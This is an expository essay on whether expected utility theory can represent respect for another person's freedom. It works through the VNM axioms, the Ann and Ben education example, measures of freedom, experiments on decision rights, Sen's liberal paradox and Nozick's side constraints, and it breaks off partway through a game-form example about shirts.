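# Respect for Another Agent's Freedom and Expected Utility: A Constraint on Procedures or a Feature of Outcomes?

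## Expected utility and what it counts as an outcome

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns each possible outcome of an act a number, its utility. She multiplies each number by the probability that the act would lead to that outcome, adds up the results, and prefers the act with the highest total. Economists use the theory to explain, for example, why people buy insurance, and many moral philosophers use a version of it when an act's effects are uncertain. Its modern form dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. The numerical rating that their theorem supplies is called a von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility function.

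Expected utility theory assigns numbers to outcomes, so it seems ill suited to values that concern how a result comes about. A leading example is respect for another agent's freedom to make meaningful choices, which some writers have concluded no VNM utility function can express. Whether they are right depends heavily on what counts as an outcome, which the theory leaves open.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

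An outcome is whatever the utility function takes as its input. In textbook cases it is a prize, such as a holiday. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of a week in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of a week in Amsterdam. A guaranteed week in Cardiff is also a lottery, with all the probability on one outcome, and a lottery may have other lotteries among its prizes. The probabilities may be objective chances or an agent's own degrees of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the mathematics favours neither reading. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* makes the same point about the VNM theorem, which requires only that the agent starts with precise probabilities.

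An agent who prefers one thing to another takes it to be more desirable, or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that a preference is always some agent's, which distinguishes it from the claim that one thing is simply better than another. Some economists identify preference with choice itself, but most philosophers treat it as a judgment that helps to explain choice. An agent who ranks two things equally is indifferent between them.

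### The four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The VNM axioms are conditions on her preferences over all lotteries with these cities as prizes.

- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent. The traveller may rank Cardiff and Bangkok level, but she may not declare them beyond comparison.
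- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Given the preferences above, she must prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam.
- Independence: she prefers A to B exactly when she prefers a chance p of A, and otherwise C, to the same chance p of B, and otherwise C, for any C and any p above zero. As she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she must prefer a ticket split evenly between Cardiff and Amsterdam to one split evenly between Bangkok and Amsterdam.
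- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of them is worse. She would swap a certain week in Bangkok for a ticket almost sure to yield Cardiff, but not for one almost sure to yield Amsterdam.

Each of these can be disputed. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences challenges completeness with the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies in *On expected utility* (2022) that an agent who refuses to compare two options leaves the decision to something else and gains nothing by doing so.

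The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to trade a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, pays to swap it for C, pays again for B, and pays a third time for A. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of her earlier trades. Independence rests on the idea that a part common to two lotteries should not affect the choice between them. Continuity ensures that the agent's preferences respond to small changes in probability, though some writers doubt this axiom when one of the outcomes is a catastrophe.

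### The theorem

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, O₁ to Oₙ. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The expected utility of a lottery L that gives each outcome Oᵢ the probability pᵢ is

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

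The main idea of the proof, which Carlsmith sketches, is to measure utility using probabilities. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. For any outcome in between, we find the lottery over the best and worst that the agent ranks equally with it, and that outcome's utility is the lottery's chance of the best outcome. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (the best outcome) and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam (the worst), then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

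Suppose a lottery gives her an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. By independence, replacing Bangkok with the ticket makes the lottery no better or worse for her. The lottery then gives her a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so its utility is 3/8. This equals its expected utility, 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and independence guarantees that she prefers the larger chance of the best.

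The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4, and the new function is u′ = 4u + 1. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. In mathematical terms, u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. So zero utility has no special meaning, and neither does "twice the utility". Ratios between differences do have meaning. On either scale, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. We also can't use the numbers to make comparisons between people. Two travellers may share the same function even if one loves Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad of the three cities.

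### Representing preferences and computing utilities

The theorem is about which patterns of preference a utility function can represent. A utility function cannot represent a cycle, because no three numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). When it can represent an agent's preferences, we choose the numbers to fit those preferences, and the agent need not know about them. Carlsmith points out that defenders of the theory generally claim that ideally rational agents act like maximisers of expected utility, without requiring them to calculate it before each decision.

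Thoma makes a related distinction between the theory as a standard for judging acts and the theory as a guide to choosing them. An act can meet the standard even if the agent reached it by habit or a rule of thumb, and the theory could be a good standard but a poor guide if people are bad at estimating expected utilities. She connects this point to Herbert Simon's distinction between procedural and substantive rationality. An agent's decision procedure, or algorithm, is the rule or computation she uses to get from her information and options to a choice. The VNM theorem places no condition on this procedure, so two agents with quite different procedures may have the same preferences and hence the same utility function.

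Constructivists and realists, in Thoma's terms, disagree about what utility is. Constructivists regard it as only a convenient summary of preferences, while realists take it to measure something psychological, such as strength of desire. Neither view requires a VNM utility function to measure the agent's pleasure. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, distinguishes VNM utility, which characterises what an agent would choose, from her well-being. For example, someone who prefers to give up her own comfort for a stranger maximises her utility by doing so.

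### Acts with the same odds

The axioms concern lotteries, but people choose between acts, so applying the theorem requires first replacing each act with the lottery it produces. This step assumes that the agent must rank two acts equally if they give the same probability distribution over outcomes, an assumption that lists of the axioms usually leave out.

The assumption is a strong condition, arguably as consequential as any of the numbered axioms, though it can look like mere bookkeeping. Once a single lottery represents both acts, indifference between them follows, since nobody strictly prefers a thing to itself. Who performs the act, what steps it involves and what alternatives it closes off therefore matter only if they change the probabilities or appear in the outcomes themselves.

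Some authors do state a version of it openly. *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2014) begins with actions, states of the world, and a function that gives the consequence of each action in each state. It then needs a "consequentialist axiom" to get from preferences over actions to preferences over the corresponding maps from states to consequences. A further step leads from those maps to probability distributions over consequences.

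The theorem also treats a two-stage gamble as the same lottery as a single draw with the same final odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a technical assumption, but it already excludes an agent who values the suspense of a second draw. *VNM expected utility theory* gives the general condition that the source of the randomness must not itself matter to the agent, or the proof fails.

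The same post discusses a parent with one car to give away. She has no preference about whether her son or her daughter gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick. Suppose the only outcomes are "the son has the car" and "the daughter has the car". Independence then requires her to be indifferent between tossing the coin and picking a child, because the toss is an even mixture of two outcomes she ranks equally. If she thinks the children are equally likely to win a race for the keys, the equal-distribution assumption also implies that the toss is no better than letting them race.

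Suppose instead that "the son has the car after a fair toss" and "the son has the car after a race" are different outcomes. The toss and the race then have different distributions over outcomes, so she can prefer the toss without violating any axiom. The post proposes a similar repair, in which an outcome is slightly better when a toss produces it, but concedes that this fits poorly with a theorem whose proof treats the source of the randomness as irrelevant.

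### End results and full histories

The strength of the equal-distribution assumption therefore depends on how much an outcome includes. An end result is an outcome described without saying how it came about, such as the son having the car. A full history also includes the acts, options and procedures that led to it, such as his mother tossing a coin when she could have picked him outright. The economist Amartya Sen calls these the "culmination outcome" and the "comprehensive outcome". In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argued that preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it, and that someone with such preferences can still be maximising.

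The theorem does not settle which description to use. *VNM Theorem*, by abramdemski, starts from "some set of outcomes" and builds the lotteries from them. According to Thoma, theorists who have addressed the question tend to favour rich descriptions. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences, wanted an outcome to cover "everything that might happen to the person". By the philosopher James Joyce's test, a description has left something out if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some circumstance present to the same outcome with it absent. Once a description passes this test, the act that produced the outcome can make no further difference to its value, because the description already includes every feature of the act that mattered.

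The philosopher Richard Jeffrey went further and defined each outcome so that it entails the act that led to it. Two different acts then never share an outcome, so they never have the same distribution, and the equal-distribution assumption no longer constrains the choice between them. Descriptions this detailed are unmanageable in practice, and Joyce accepts that real agents use coarser ones. He thinks this is rational when they have good reason to believe that the full description would give the same answer.

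Carlsmith takes the outcomes to be entire worlds. He imagines an agent outside all of these worlds who helps God decide which one to create. He does this to separate the agent's act of choosing from the outcome, which includes everything anyone does inside a world. He grants, though, that all actual choosing happens inside the world.

### Ann and Ben

Ann controls the money for Ben's education. He can study medicine or music, which cost the same, but he cannot pay for either without her. Ann has three options. She can let Ben choose and fund whatever he picks; from what she knows of him, she believes he will choose medicine with probability 0.9 and music with probability 0.1. She can draw a ball from an urn that holds ninety balls marked "medicine" and ten marked "music", and fund only the course marked on that ball. Or she can impose medicine by refusing to pay for anything else, and Ben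 will go along with it.

| Ann's act | Probability of medicine | Probability of music | What settles Ben's career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the choice to Ben | 0.9 | 0.1 | Ben's decision |
| Draw from the urn | 0.9 | 0.1 | The ball |
| Impose medicine | 1 | 0 | Ann's decision |

The 0.9 in the top row is Ann's degree of belief about a person, while the 0.9 in the row below is the proportion of balls in an urn. Either kind can serve as a probability in a VNM lottery.

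The case has two outcomes if we count only end results, since Ben becomes either a doctor or a musician. It has at least five if we count full histories, because Ben may become a doctor by his own choice, by the draw or by Ann's decision, and a musician by his own choice or by the draw.

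## What respecting someone's freedom requires

If Ann funds whatever Ben picks, most people would say that she respects his freedom to make a meaningful choice. It is harder to say exactly what she has given him. The philosopher Gerald MacCallum proposed in 1967 that every claim about freedom has three parts: someone is free from some constraint to do, be or become something. According to *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote 2021), most discussions start from this formula and disagree mainly about which constraints count. Possible constraints on Ben include having only one option, having two that hardly differ, having someone else decide for him, and getting his way only while Ann stays friendly.

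### Four senses of freedom

"Freedom to make meaningful choices" can therefore mean at least four things.

- Number: the agent has more than one option.
- Variety: the options differ in ways that matter.
- Self-direction: the agent's own deliberation settles the result.
- Security: nobody would have interfered even if the agent had chosen otherwise, or if other people had been less friendly.

These don't always go together in practice. The table below adds three cases to Ann's original options. In the first, she offers Ben two medical courses that are nearly the same. In the second, Ben has his own money and nobody can stop him from using it. In the third, which comes from John Locke, a man wakes up in a room with someone he longs to talk to and is glad to stay, not knowing that the door is locked.

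| Case | Number | Variety | Self-direction | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann leaves the choice to Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ann draws from the urn | No | No | No | No |
| Ann imposes medicine | No | No | No | No |
| Ann offers two similar medical courses | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ben has his own money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The locked room | No | No | Disputed | No |

When Ann draws from the urn, Ben may end up in either career, but neither is an option for him because he can't bring about either one.

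Ben's lack of security when Ann leaves the choice to him is easy to miss, because she does nothing to obstruct him. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* (Rubel, Castro and Pham 2021) discusses a woman whose government lets her vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, and nobody stops her, but he could have refused. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, she is unfree because her husband dominates her. Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, which requires interference to be "absent over variations in how far others are hostile or friendly". Christian List and Laura Valentini defend a similar view, freedom as independence. They count any constraint that other people impose, justified or not, whereas Pettit is concerned with arbitrary interference, which is roughly interference that the person who suffers it does not control.

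Ben is in much the same position as the wife. He can study what he likes because Ann is willing to pay, and she could change her mind. None of her three acts gives him security. To provide it, she would have to give up control of the money, for instance by putting it in a trust that she can't revoke.

Security can also fail because of what Ben chooses. Suppose Ann promises to fund either course but would refuse to pay for music. If Ben picks medicine, as he probably will, Ann never refuses, and he may never learn that she would have. But medicine was his only option all along. If Ann would instead pay for either course out of fondness for him, he does have two options, though they depend on her attitude.

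The man in the locked room wants to stay and decides to, so his deliberation explains why he stays. But he would have stayed whatever he had decided. Harry Frankfurt used cases with this structure in 1969 to argue that people can be morally responsible for acts they could not have avoided. The man has self-direction if deliberation settles a result just by producing it, but not if the result must also depend on how he deliberates.

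### Counting options

Social choice theorists have tried to define when one set of options offers more freedom than another. They start with a finite collection of possible options and call any non-empty subset an opportunity set, from which the agent can choose exactly one option. They write A ≿ B when opportunity set A offers at least as much freedom as opportunity set B, A ≻ B when A offers more, and A ~ B when they offer the same amount.

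In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for a transitive ranking of opportunity sets by the freedom of choice they offer.

- Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. Someone with a single option has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is.
- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options. Having two options gives more freedom than having just one of them.
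- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets does not change how they compare.

The last axiom, independence, resembles the VNM axiom of the same name, except that both sides share an extra option instead of a chance of some prize.

Together, the axioms imply that A ≿ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B. To see why, suppose that Ben's possible options are medicine in Leeds, medicine in Bristol, and music. By the indifference axiom, {music} ~ {Bristol}. By independence, adding Leeds to both sets preserves the ranking, so {Leeds, music} ~ {Leeds, Bristol}. The same reasoning works for larger sets, so exchanging one option for another never changes the amount of freedom. We can turn any set into any other of the same size by exchanging options one at a time, so sets of the same size rank equally.

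We still need to show that larger sets rank higher. Strict monotonicity gives {Leeds, Bristol} ≻ {Leeds}. Adding music to both sides gives {Leeds, Bristol, music} ≻ {Leeds, music}. In general, some set with n + 1 options ranks above some set with n options. Since all sets of the same size rank equally, every set with n + 1 options ranks above every set with n.

Pattanaik and Xu described counting as a "naive principle", and Cote reports that they later rejected the conditions that led to it. Ben's case suggests that the problem is Independence, which does not allow the value of a new option to depend on what is already in the set. If Ben can already study medicine in Leeds, being able to study music adds much more to his freedom than being able to study medicine in Bristol.

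Sen objected, in a reply published the same year, that a measure of freedom can't ignore what the agent values. Three options that she finds dreadful do not give her as much freedom as three that she finds splendid, although counting ranks them equally. He also rejected the indifference axiom, because he thought it matters whether someone without a choice has to do what she would have chosen anyway or something she would hate. Cote disagrees and finds this axiom more certain than any theory that denies it. He thinks the quality of the options affects how valuable a person's freedom is, but not how much of it she has. The difference may not matter much for Ann's purposes. If she cares about how valuable Ben's freedom is, she has to consider the quality of his options on either view.

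Variety is hard to account for when ranking sets of options by how much freedom they give. One natural rule is that adding x to a set gives at least as much freedom as adding y exactly when x differs more from its closest match in the set than y does from its own. But according to Cote, Martin van Hees proved in 2004 that no transitive ranking can satisfy this rule when there are four or more possible options.

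Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe instead assign weights to attributes of options, a method that Sher (2015) adopts in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*. They score a set of options by adding up the weights of the attributes found in at least one option. Suppose that a medical career and a musical career each have weight 3, while living in Leeds and living in Bristol each have weight 1. Medicine in Leeds and medicine in Bristol together score 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, because the medical career counts only once. Medicine in Leeds and music in Leeds together score 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The method captures the extra variety in the second set, but someone has to choose the weights.

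### Options and uncertain tastes

The economist David Kreps gave a quite different account of why options matter in 1979. In his model, an agent picks a menu now and an option from that menu later, without yet knowing what she will want. The value of a menu M is

V(M) = Σₛ p(s) · max u(x, s),

where s ranges over the tastes she might turn out to have, p(s) is the probability of each, and the maximum is over the options x in M. In other words, we find the best option on the menu for each possible taste, and average their utilities. Extra options are valuable only because they might turn out to be the best ones. Kreps did not present this as a theory of political freedom, but Sher notes that Kenneth Arrow suggested using such a model as one in 1995.

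Ann, as before, is 90% sure that Ben will want medicine. Ben's utility is 1 if he gets the career he wants and 0 if he gets the other. If he chooses for himself, he always gets what he wants, so his expected utility is 1. If Ann imposes medicine, it is 0.9. If she draws from the urn, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The urn gives each career the same probability as it would have if Ben chose, but ignores which career he wants. It does even worse than imposing medicine. Ann can therefore prefer to let Ben choose without valuing procedures, as long as her outcomes include whether his career suits him. This explains at least some of the appeal of letting people choose.

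Instrumental value can't fully explain why freedom matters. Once Ann is certain that Ben will want medicine, the menus {medicine} and {medicine, music} both have value 1, so the option of music adds nothing. By the same reasoning, unlocking the door for a man who is sure to stay has no value. Sher gives the example of a citizen so loyal that she would never criticise her government. The right to criticise it has no instrumental value for her, but many people would still object if the government took that right away from her alone.

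Sher therefore distinguishes the option value of a menu, which is the value in Kreps's model, from its access value, which comes from being able to bring about certain things whether or not one ever does. He proves that, under certain conditions, an overall measure that increases with both and depends on nothing else must be a weighted average:

overall value = α · option value + (1 − α) · access value, with α between 0 and 1.

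Option value and access value have the same mathematical form, but the numbers for option value come from facts about what people are likely to want, while those for access value require a judgment about which abilities matter for freedom. Someone who gives weight to access value will treat the loyal citizen as if she might one day want to criticise the government, even though she never will.

A person's menu also depends on how other people behave. Sher compares owning a bicycle with sharing one. If someone else is using the shared bicycle a third of the time, each destination on the menu becomes a lottery with a 2/3 chance of getting there and a 1/3 chance of staying at home. The chance of getting there may be low partly because people keep the bicycle in their rooms in case they need it later. So we can't determine how free anyone is to travel just from the rule that everyone may use the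 bicycle.

### What people pay to keep a decision

Some people will accept a worse result to make a decision themselves. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much worse a result people would accept. They paired principals with agents in ten games. Whoever held the decision right chose one of two projects and an effort level e from 0 to 100, which was also the project's percentage chance of success. The effort cost that person k · e², where k was a small constant. In most games the principal earned more from one project and the agent from the other.

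The principal held the decision right at first. She named a minimum effort, and the right passed to the agent if the agent had chosen at least that much. She therefore did best by naming the effort level at which she was indifferent between keeping the right and handing it over.

In one of the games, success paid the principal 180 points with her preferred project and 140 with the agent's, while failure paid her 100 with either. The constant k was 0.01. If she cares only about her own expected earnings, her best effort level is 40, and she expects 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 100 − 16 = 116 points. If the agent takes over and puts in an effort of 40, she also expects 0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 100 = 116, so she should ask for at least 40. If she asks for at least 90 instead, she refuses to delegate unless she expects to earn at least 136 points from it, about 17% more than she expects from deciding herself.

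She might set a demand that high only because she dislikes risk or cares about the agent's earnings. To address this, the second part of the experiment gave each principal lotteries with the same odds and the same payments to both people as in the first part, but with no decision to delegate. One lottery matched the result of keeping control, and the other matched the result of delegating to an agent who did the bare minimum she had asked for. She stated the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each. If she placed no value on the decision right itself, the two amounts should have been the same. On average, principals valued the delegation lottery 16.7% more than the control lottery.

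Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne, in a paper with the same main title as the original, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. The figure for their 60 individual principals was 17.0%, statistically indistinguishable from the first result. They also tested 30 two-person teams, which averaged 17.6%. The 21 teams whose members reported no trouble deciding together averaged 8.6%, and the other nine averaged 38.7%. Nine teams is a very small sample, and the experimenters sorted the teams using a questionnaire that members filled in afterwards, so it is unclear whether conflict made people more reluctant to give up the decision.

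Buffat and colleagues published the final version of their replication in 2023. FORRT's online atlas of replications, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, lists only this one and counts it as a success. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) also found that people in France and Japan value decision rights for their own sake.

These results don't show why people value holding the right. A principal who keeps it gets to choose, has power over the agent's earnings, and prevents the agent from interfering with her own. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to separate these motives and found that aversion to interference best explained participants' behavior. Most did not value the right for the pleasure of choosing or for power over someone else. This suggests that self-direction and security matter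 more to them than having many options.

The experiments measure what people want for themselves, whereas Ann has to decide how to treat someone else. Still, they give her some reason to think that Ben would accept a slightly worse career in order to choose it himself. They also show that a preference about who decides can be valued in money, like any other preference. In the model behind the measurements, a principal's utility can depend on who makes the decision as well as on the payments, which amounts to describing the outcome in more detail.

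### Prediction and steering

Suppose Ann gets to know Ben so well that her predictions about him are never wrong. She writes "medicine" on a slip of paper, seals it in an envelope and lets him choose between medicine and music. He chooses medicine. If he had been going to choose music, she would have written "music". Her prediction removed none of his options and didn't affect his thinking, so he is as free as he was before in all four senses.

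She may still reduce his freedom by acting on the prediction, for example by enrolling him in medicine without letting him choose. In Kreps's model this is no loss, because Ben gets what he would have picked, but his deliberation no longer determines what he studies. Sher points out that choosing, rather than receiving what someone predicts we will want, has the practical advantage of letting us adjust to circumstances at the time. This advantage shrinks as predictions get better, and a perfect predictor would remove it, but the loss of self-direction would remain.

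Alternatively, Ann could let Ben choose but set aside no money for music, since she knows he won't ask for it. Because her prediction is accurate, she can easily remove that option without anyone noticing, which leaves Ben in the same position as the man in the locked room.

Someone who steers Ben fits his choice to her own aim, while a predictor fits her prediction to his choice. Suppose Ann wants a doctor in the family. Whenever Ben seems to lean towards music, she tells him invented stories about penniless violinists, and she would tell him worse ones if those failed. He still has two options and still deliberates. But as long as Ann's aim stays the same, he ends up in medicine whatever his initial leanings. If her aim were different and his leanings were the same, his career would change to fit her aim. When she only predicts, his career depends on his leanings, not on her aim.

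By this test, honest advice is usually not steering. Ann might change Ben's mind by telling him how many music graduates find work, but she would have given him the figures even if they had favoured music. Some cases are in between, such as when she says only true things but leaves out everything in favour of music.

Rubel and colleagues describe two ways of influencing people that can undermine their self-direction. The first works through fear, anger, addiction and similar states. Casinos use conditioning to keep people gambling, and many digital platforms use it to increase clicks and viewing time. The second exploits the ordinary limits of human reasoning. Rubel and colleagues treat autonomy as a condition of freedom separate from non-domination, because Pettit's theory mostly leaves out how people arrive at their choices. Even if Ben had his own money and nobody could block his plans,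 a clever relative might talk him into medicine by playing on his fears.

To steer Ben, Ann has to predict how he will react to her stories, so better predictions make steering easier, though a prediction she keeps to herself does him no harm.

### Who decides which choices are meaningful

Suppose Ann offers to fund Ben's studies in medicine or dentistry, but not music, because she doesn't consider music a serious career. She has already imposed her own values on him by deciding which options are worth having, even if she believes she has given him a meaningful choice.

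The philosopher Ian Carter raises a general objection of this kind, which Cote discusses at length. Carter argues that we often can't tell which options are meaningful to whom, and that liberals who want to stay neutral between views of the good life should not try. He thinks freedom is valuable even apart from the particular things it lets us do. Cote compares freedom to money, which we may want more of before we know how we will spend it.

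Carter therefore tries to measure freedom without judging the options. He starts from Hillel Steiner's formula, F/(F + U), where F is the number of acts a person can perform and U is the number that others prevent. Carter identifies acts with bodily movements and divides space and time into small cells so that the number of movements is finite. He gives an act more weight if its foreseeable effects take up more space and time. If I can start an avalanche by clapping my hands and you can't, my clap adds more to my freedom than yours does to yours.

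This avoids judgments about what is worthwhile, but physical size is a poor guide to what people care about in a choice. Ben's career matters more to him than any avalanche. The measure is also very hard to apply. Cote points out that to assess someone's freedom of speech, we would have to estimate the movements and physical consequences of everything she might say.

Even a simple count of options depends on how we describe them. If Ann lists twelve medical specialities and one entry for music, medicine seems to offer far more freedom than music. Cote accepts that describing options at the level of detail we find relevant involves a value judgment, but adds that the formal approach does not require any particular description.

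Ann could ask Ben which options matter to him. This is probably the best remedy in ordinary cases, but it is not completely neutral either. Rubel and colleagues imagine someone who grows up in a closed religious community, learns from it what counts as an adequate range of options, and so may be satisfied with very few. They warn against drawing conclusions about real people from this example, but it shows that accepting someone's view of his own options can mean accepting whatever shaped that view.

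Sher accepts that value judgments are necessary and asks for explicit ones about which attributes matter for freedom, how much each matters, and how access should trade off against instrumental benefits. Ann can avoid most of these questions if she funds whatever Ben picks, but not if she wants a VNM utility function that gives weight to his freedom. Completeness requires her to rank every pair of lotteries, including those that offer Ben different restricted menus, so she has to decide how much each menu is worth.

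## Rights as rankings of outcomes or as rules of the game

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking or choice for a society. Since 1970, economists and philosophers have argued about where individual rights fit into it. Some treat a right as a condition on how a society ranks outcomes, while others treat it as a rule about what people may do, whatever the outcome. Ann faces much the same choice with Ben. She can give his freedom some weight in her ranking of outcomes, or rule out deciding for him before she ranks anything.

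### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even a very small amount of individual liberty can conflict with what everyone wants. He considered rules that turn people's preferences into a social ranking, and set three conditions for such rules.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of individual preferences.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
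- Minimal liberty: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes. Someone is decisive over x and y if society must rank x above y whenever she prefers x, and y above x whenever she prefers y.

The two outcomes in a person's pair should differ only in something personal to her. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Liberty and welfare* (1982), quotes Sen's example of someone who wants his own walls to be pink rather than white, with everything else the same. Sen's theorem is that no rule can meet all three conditions and always avoid cycles.

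His best-known example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would prefer to make Prude read it, and he thinks it would be a waste if nobody did. Let N, P and L stand for nobody, Prude and Lewd reading the book, and let ≻ now mean "ranks above". Prude's ranking is N ≻ P ≻ L, and Lewd's is P ≻ L ≻ N.

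1. N and P differ only in whether Prude reads the book, so Prude is decisive over them. He prefers N, so society must rank N ≻ P.
2. L and N differ only in whether Lewd reads the book, so Lewd is decisive over them. He prefers L, so society must rank L ≻ N.
3. Both of them prefer P to L, so by the Pareto principle society must rank P ≻ L.

Together these give P ≻ L ≻ N ≻ P. Whichever outcome society picks, it ranks another one higher. The two rights alone would leave L as the only choice, but both people prefer P to L.

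The same thing can happen whichever pairs the two people are decisive over. If they are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict when they disagree about it. If their pairs share one outcome, the book example applies with the outcomes relabelled. Suppose instead that the first person is decisive over x and y, the second is decisive over z and w, and all four outcomes are different. Suppose also that the first person ranks them w ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z and the second ranks them y ≻ z ≻ w ≻ x. Their rights give x ≻ y and z ≻ w. Both prefer w to x and y to z, so the Pareto principle completes the cycle w ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w.

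Sen blamed the Pareto principle. According to Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), Sen concluded that the principle was unacceptable "as a universal rule", although he granted that there is something central in the idea that a community can't reject preferences all its members share.

Hillinger and Lapham blamed Sen's definition of liberty. They saw no general presumption in favour of individual choice when the choice affects other people's welfare, and Lewd's reading the book makes Prude unhappy. Sen (1971), in a reply with the same title, pointed out that this kind of liberalism protects a person's freedom only as long as nobody objects. It therefore adds nothing to the Pareto principle and gives no protection to someone who wants to read a book that the majority dislikes.

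Weaker rights do not avoid the problem either. Maurice Salles suggested that when someone prefers x to y, society should only need to avoid ranking y above x. Salles and Zhang, in *Rights Revisited, and Limited*, report that he still obtained impossibility theorems like Sen's. In the book example, the weaker rights make N at least as good as P, and L at least as good as N. If the social ranking is complete and transitive, L is at least as good as P, which contradicts the third step.

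Chang's own solution is to let people waive their rights. He thinks principles of fairness should apply only when they protect someone who is willing to invoke them, so they never require an outcome that is worse for everyone. If Prude and Lewd both prefer P, they can each waive their right and have it. This preserves the Pareto principle but, unlike Sen's condition, makes the force of a right depend on whether its holder wants to use it.

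### Nozick's side constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that rights rank outcomes. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and that a social ranking applies only to what is left. Suppose the residents of a street each choose the colour of their own walls, and then the council decides where to put a bus stop. The council can rank the possible sites in line with the Pareto principle, but it can't choose different wall colours, even if everyone would prefer them.

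In the book example, Prude and Lewd each decide whether to read the book. Once both have decided, society has nothing left to rank. Both may still prefer P to L, but P is no longer available.

This reply works only if everyone can exercise their rights at once. Pattanaik and Xu (2006) observe in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* that Prude and Lewd can't both be free to read a single copy, so someone has to allocate it. Nozick's account fits the case better if each has a copy.

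Nozick's reply reflects his general view that rights are side constraints, which limit what someone may do to promote her goals. If G(a) measures how well an act a serves her goals, she should choose the act that maximises G(a) from among those that violate nobody's rights. Rights do not appear in G, so she never weighs them against her goals. Nozick thought this applied even when violating one right would prevent several other violations, though he left open whether rights still hold when the alternative is a catastrophe. He justified side constraints by the Kantian principle that people are ends and not merely means.

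If Ann accepts a side constraint against taking the decision away from Ben, she rules out imposing medicine and drawing from the urn, and then compares the acts that remain. If she instead treats his freedom as a goal, she weighs it against the extra 0.1 probability that he will become a doctor, and she will impose medicine if she wants a doctor in the family badly enough.

### Game forms and shirts

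Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden and others formalized Nozick's idea using game forms. A game form consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a function that gives the outcome of every combination of strategies. Adding the players' preferences makes it a game. On this account, to have a right is to have a set of strategies that one may play, whatever the outcome, while other people may not play certain strategies in response.

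In *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argued that Sen's account often conflicts with our intuitions about rights. In their counterexample, two people, here called Carla and Dan, each have a white shirt and a blue shirt and the right to choose which to wear. Carla mostly wants their shirts to match, and Dan mostly wants them to differ.

| Carla's shirt | Dan's shirt | Carla's ranking | Dan's ranking |
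|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 1st | 3rd |
| White | Blue | 3rd | 1st |
| Blue | White | 4th | 2nd |
| Blue | Blue | 2nd | 4th |

They get dressed at the same time and know nothing about each other's preferences. Suppose both are cautious and choose the shirt whose worst possible result is better. Carla's worst result is her third choice if she wears white and her fourth if she wears blue, so she wears white. Dan's worst results rank the same way, so he wears white too.

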